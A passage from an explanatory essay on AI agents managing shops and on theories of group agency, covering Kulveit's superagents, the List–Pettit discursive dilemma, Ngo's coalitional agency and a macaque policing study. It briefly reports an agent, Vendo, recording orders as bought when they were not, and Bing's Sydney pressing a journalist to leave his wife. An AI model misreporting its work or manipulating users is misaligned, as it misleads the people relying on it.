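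In San Francisco, Luna inspects the shop through photographs. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix, to remove it. Felix ignores some requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off, but says it is almost as if he runs the store and the AI has a checklist.

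It is hard to say how much these agents decide for themselves. According to Luna's post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent approved stock orders and schedule changes alone, and referred a broken checkout tool to its human "Board". An AI agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and SFGate's reporter thought humans still had to approve every decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes businesses without human decision-makers in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The dismissal in August does not fit that description very well.

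Lichtenberg also reports a test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and recognized a forged letter as fake, so it was harder to manipulate than Claudius. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A manager who relied on Vendo's records would have thought the orders were on schedule.

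Petersson says the vending machines now run so well that he doubts humans could do much better, but that performance falls as a business becomes more complicated. Both claims come from the company promoting the idea, and evidence from its shops supports the second much more strongly. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform its agents use to run these businesses. With enough similar shops on Pion, researchers could give some a manager like Cash and compare them with the rest.

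## When a group of agents has goals of its own

Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, while the shop's employees presumably want a decent wage and manageable hours. It is less clear whether the shop as a whole has a goal that differs from all of theirs. People often speak of organisations as having their own goals, for example when they say that a supermarket chain wants to drive out its rivals. In theories of control and of the firm, a designer or owner usually gives the group its goal, and the question is how well the group serves it.

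In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, called for a mathematical theory of agents ("superagents") composed of other agents ("subagents"). His post is an edited conversation with Claude, which he asked to play an inquisitive interviewer.

### When does a group count as an agent?

Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a superagent from agents that merely happen to be together, so he uses a practical test based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics, the *design stance* on what the thing is supposed to do, and the *intentional stance* on its beliefs and goals. In an interview (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), he gives the example of a cat. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words,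 while a physical description of the same cat would be very long.

A group passes the test if a description of its beliefs and goals is similarly short and helps predict what it does. Kulveit is interested in cases where such a description works for both the group and its members, as it does for a company and its staff. A crowd in a shopping centre probably fails the test, because a model of individual shoppers predicts its behaviour better.

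A short description of a group's goals is not enough if it predicts badly. Saying that the robotaxis wanted to block the streets during the San Francisco blackout would have wrongly predicted that they would keep blocking them once the signals worked again. The test also sets no threshold for how well a description must predict. Describing a company by its goals may predict its next takeover bid well and its response to a fire badly, so whether it counts as having goals may depend on what the observer wants to know.

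### What a theory would have to describe

Game theory is good at describing agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Kulveit wants something comparable for the relation between a whole and its parts, and sets three requirements:

- The theory must use the same type of object at every level. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is not an agent. Kulveit calls a theory that meets this requirement *scale-free*.
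- It must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.
- Its objects must be agents, with something like beliefs and goals.

Cults show why the requirement about real situations is hard to meet. A cult's members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, yet they approve of what they are doing. In a theory that describes people only by their preferences, a cult and its members would be in perfect agreement, as a happy family and its members might be. Kulveit thinks the difference is that a good family makes its members more able to act, while a cult makes them less able.

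Kulveit finds existing theories incomplete. Voting theory describes how members' preferences produce a group decision, but not what it means for a company to want more loyal employees. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's method for dividing a world into an agent and its environment, do not include goals. Market models describe influence in both directions, since traders set prices and prices affect traders, but Kulveit suspects that these models are not expressive enough and that weaker members could lose out to stronger ones.

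Kulveit wants the theory to help with AI *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Part of his argument concerns conflicts inside a single AI system, because developers train a model to have several aims, such as being helpful and harmless, and these can clash. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, tried to convince a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw this as a failure of alignment. Kulveit does not dispute that, but points out that Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot and the journalist got a famous story. If nobody specifies how to settle conflicts between aims, almost any behaviour serves one of them. He hopes a theory could state precisely what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for values to change fairly.

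Companies and states treat people well partly because they need them, and Kulveit worries that this reason will weaken as they hand more of their thinking to AI. He draws an analogy with countries that live off oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because their rulers depend less on citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that countries which had good institutions before the wealth arrived may follow a different path. If he is right and the analogy holds, it also matters whether good institutions are in place before the shift to AI.

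### Three judges and a contradiction

A group needs consistent beliefs to count as an agent in Kulveit's sense. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, show that a group's beliefs may be inconsistent even if each member's beliefs are consistent.

Their example is a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

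| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority finds a valid contract, a breach and no liability. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The court can follow the votes on the premises and find the defendant liable, or follow the votes on the conclusion and find the defendant not liable.

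Their theorem shows that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. It covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No procedure can meet all six of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A way to relax it | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of rational individual views | Encourage members to converge | It may fail when they do not |
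| Anonymity | Swapping the members' names never changes the result | Give one person authority | Members lose their equal say |
| Systematicity | The same rule applies to every proposition, and only the votes on that proposition count | Vote on the premises and deduce the rest | The group may overrule its members on the conclusion |
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation | Require a very large majority | Many questions stay open |
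| Consistency | The group never accepts a proposition and its negation | Tolerate contradictions | The group's views cannot guide action |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from its views | Ignore some implications | Contradictions appear as soon as anyone draws the conclusions |

In the proof for three people, judges 1 and 3 accept that there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 accept that there was a breach, and judges 1 and 2 accept that there were not both. Each claim therefore has two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has rejected the claim that there were not both, so completeness forces it to accept that there were both. But then it must also accept that there was a contract, which it has rejected.

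### The price of a consistent group

A group can avoid the problem even if its members disagree on some questions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that a restriction called *unidimensional alignment* is enough. The members must be able to stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so majority voting gives the group that person's views, which are consistent. The three judges cannot form such a line because each disagrees with both of the others on one question, so all three would need to stand at one of the line's two ends.

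Requiring a large majority works for a different reason. With three propositions to judge, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds. If more than two thirds of the members accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. That member is consistent, so the three claims must be compatible. In a court of three, however, this threshold requires unanimity, so these judges would decide nothing.

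Voting on the premises can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and so opposes giving up the rise. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group decides to give it up.

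People can also disagree about which propositions are the premises. Some may find it easier to judge a general claim first and then adjust their views on the details. A coordinator who chooses what the group votes on can therefore influence the result, even without having a vote.

The theorem means that a group cannot always be rational if its view on each question is just a count of its members' views on that question. It does not rule out rational groups, and List and Pettit describe systematicity as a demanding condition. A group that reasons from its premises may reach conclusions of its own, as the employees did.

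It also applies only to yes-or-no judgements. If the judges are certain, averaging their answers gives a probability of 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for both, which is coherent. But a court has to give a verdict, and if it accepts whatever is more likely than not, the contradiction returns.

### Two players who toss coins

One reply to Kulveit's post sketches how to test whether a set of agents has intent as a group. The model, which its author calls extremely simplistic, starts with a single agent. The agent chooses a decision d, the world is in some state w, and a known process G turns the two into an outcome o. The model ascribes intent to the agent if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function u for which its actual choice is the only one that maximises

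E[u(o)], where w follows ζ(d) and o follows G(d, w)

Because ζ depends on d, the agent may believe the world responds to its choice. To test a group, the model treats the members' combined choices as one decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each player can have an individual reason to toss. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two results match and the other wins if they differ. If the first player wants a match but believes that the other will always counter a definite choice, then choosing heads or tails would always lose, while tossing would win half the time, so tossing is the best choice. A similar reason can explain the second player's toss.

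As a group, the players have no such reason. Two tosses give each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, so under any utility function, tossing the coins is worth the average utility of the four results. At least one result must be as good as that average, and the pair could have chosen it directly. Tossing two coins can therefore never be their only best choice. If one player chooses heads and the other tails, the pair can count as having collective intent under the model, since they might value that result above the rest.

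This captures the idea that two opponents can each have a purpose while the pair has none. But the test is easy to pass. By its standard, two strangers in different cities who happen to choose heads and tails would also have collective intent, although treating them as one agent would not help predict their next choices. The test's result also depends on the pair's surroundings. If an outsider were trying to guess the outcomes, a pair that wanted to be unpredictable would have a good reason to toss both coins.

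### Agents as coalitions

*Coalitional agency*, by former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, models an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others determines how they change. Outside pressure does not dominate the agent, but it can strengthen some goals against others. Ngo compares such an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power.

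He grants that these assumptions are speculative. For instance, a goal inside an AI system might not have enough information about its situation to defend itself. A coalition may also become less efficient if every member has a say in every decision, because this removes the separation between parts that Simon thought complex systems needed.

In 2025 Ngo developed the idea into a sketch of a scale-free theory, which would apply the same principles to a person's conflicting wishes, a company and a country. The electricity grid is a hierarchy but is not scale-free, because its three layers do different jobs.

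The sketch starts with an objection to *expected utility maximisation*, the standard theory in which an agent picks whatever has the highest average value according to its beliefs. If several such agents merge into another one, the usual result is that the new agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob share ten cakes, and each values every cake equally. The merged agent maximises

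w_A × (Alice's cakes) + w_B × (Bob's cakes)

If w_A is larger, Alice gets all ten, and if w_B is larger, Bob does. If the weights are equal, the merged agent does not care who gets them. Tossing a coin would be fair, but the merged agent could not strictly prefer the toss to both definite outcomes. The loser would also have a reason to break the deal.

Critics replied that the example makes the unusual assumption that each extra cake is worth as much as the last. If each extra cake is worth less, an equally weighted sum splits the cakes evenly. Agents that do value every cake equally should also be willing to gamble on getting all of them. Critics also argued that any agreement that cannot be improved for one side without harming the other corresponds to some weighted sum, or to a lottery between such sums.

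Ngo accepts much of this but thinks it ignores the problem of trust. Agents can lie about their utilities, as the northern district's supervisor did to get cheaper sorting hours, and the loser can break a promise. So he expects coalitions to choose procedures that reward honesty, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. His argument is strongest when agents cannot inspect each other, because AI systems that could verify each other's goals would have less need for such procedures.

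### Can active inference supply the mathematics?

Ngo and Kulveit both draw on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change the prediction or use the body to make it come true. In Kulveit's example, a person who expects to be holding a cup of tea can correct the error by picking one up. Some expectations, such as a normal body temperature, hardly change, so they act as goals.

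The natural logarithms of probabilities can then serve as utilities. If an agent expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, the utilities of the two outcomes are −0.11 and −2.30. Kulveit likes the theory because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs and has predictions travelling both up and down between levels. He considers it unfinished, and compares its mathematics to physics in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was still being developed.

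Ngo objects that active inference treats one level differently from the rest, since the goals inside an agent cooperate while separate agents can compete. In his 2025 sketch, subagents would instead settle their predictions through a betting market, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. One way to vote is to pick a ballot at random. If the court followed one randomly chosen judge on every question, it would always be consistent, but it would find the defendant liable only a third of the time. If it picked a new judge at random for each question, it would contradict itself in 13 cases out of 27.

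None of these proposals fully meets Kulveit's requirements:

| | Same type of object at every level | Rich relations between levels | Beliefs and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of collective intent | Yes | No, it only tests whether a group has intent | Yes, in a simple form |
| Active inference | Largely, since nearly everything is a belief | Partly, since predictions travel both ways but goals do not bargain | Yes, with goals as fixed beliefs |
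| Ngo's 2025 sketch | That is the aim, without a proof | Partly, through markets, auctions and votes | Market prices stand for beliefs and votes for goals |

Ngo hopes to show that agents bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like his modified version of active inference. He calls the work vague and tentative. Even a successful theory might leave out much of what matters, because levels differ in ways that affect behaviour. Ants in a colony live or die together, for example, whereas an employee can leave a failing company.

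### Does only the top agent matter?

A commenter on Kulveit's post asked whether the key question was still the alignment of the agents at the top of the hierarchy. If a trustworthy AI supervises the others, a theory of superagents might seem unnecessary.

Kulveit answered that the higher level in his sense need not be the more powerful one. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent made up of students, but each student can do far more than the society can. The reader had in mind a chain of command, while Kulveit meant a whole and its parts. A chief executive is at the top of a company's chain of command but is only one part of the company. The company can behave badly even if the chief executive means well, because orders lose some of their intention on the way down and employees may respond to badly chosen bonuses.

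The reader is still partly right. If a group avoids the impossibility result in List and Pettit's theorem by giving one member full authority, that member's judgements are the group's judgements, so it makes sense to examine them first.

The same reader doubted that human minds are usefully described as groups of agents, and said that computer scientists like this idea much more than neuroscientists do. On this view, an advanced AI system will have separate components that do not behave much like agents. By Kulveit's own test, there is no reason to treat the components as agents unless doing so improves predictions of what the system does.

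### Removing the police from a monkey troop

Another reader asked whether the theory should also cover what makes cooperation last, such as police forces, immune systems and social norms. Experimental evidence about one such arrangement comes from a group of monkeys.

*Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) is a study of 84 captive pigtailed macaques in Georgia, in the United States. Three of the four adult males did most of the policing, which meant breaking up fights without taking sides. They intervened in only a small share of the fights. Other monkeys acknowledged these males' status by silently baring their teeth at them in peaceful moments, and the males' power rested on this signal.

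About once every two weeks, on a randomly chosen day, the researchers separated these three males from the group for ten hours. They waited two hours to let the stress of the removal fade, then recorded every 15 minutes which monkeys were grooming, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach. They observed the group for 78 hours without the three males and 156 hours with every member present.

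Taking three monkeys away leaves the others with fewer partners even if nobody changes behaviour. To allow for this, Flack and colleagues also deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days. The difference between this imaginary removal and the real one shows how the remaining monkeys responded:

| Activity | Number of partners | How often a monkey's partners were also each other's partners |
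|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Fell | No significant change |
| Play | Fell | No significant change |
| Sitting in contact | No significant change | No significant change |
| Sitting within arm's reach | No significant change | Rose |

The monkeys also became more likely to groom, play and sit in contact with others who had a similar number of partners. They lost more indirect connections than the loss of direct partners would explain. Flack and colleagues suggest that this limits the spread of fights. If a monkey is attacked, its grooming partner may come to its aid, and then the helper's own partner may join in. With nobody to stop a fight, it is safer to have fewer such links. The researchers' earlier work found that aggression rose and friendly contact fell when the three males were away.

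The paper's summary overstates these results. It says that all four networks became smaller, less diverse and less integrated, but the number of partners fell significantly in only two. Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability* similarly reports that the monkeys formed small groups and sat apart to avoid conflict.

Removing the males could have affected the group for reasons other than the loss of policing. Flack and colleagues found that the males did not receive unusually large amounts of grooming or link otherwise separate parts of the group, and that the remaining monkeys' ranking stayed stable. Removing a low-ranking female did not have the same effect. That comparison is useful, but one low-ranking female is not a close match for three powerful males, and all the evidence comes from one captive group.

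The experiment is still fairly good evidence that a coordinator can support a group without setting its members' goals. The three males made it less dangerous to have many partners, but each monkey chose whom to groom or play with. The parcel dispatcher, by contrast, sends every driver a goal, a price, a budget or a task. The males' authority also came partly from signals that lower-ranking monkeys gave them.

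None of this makes the troop an agent with goals of its own. Each monkey's interest in avoiding fights can explain how the troop's networks changed, and saying that the troop wants peace would add little to that explanation.
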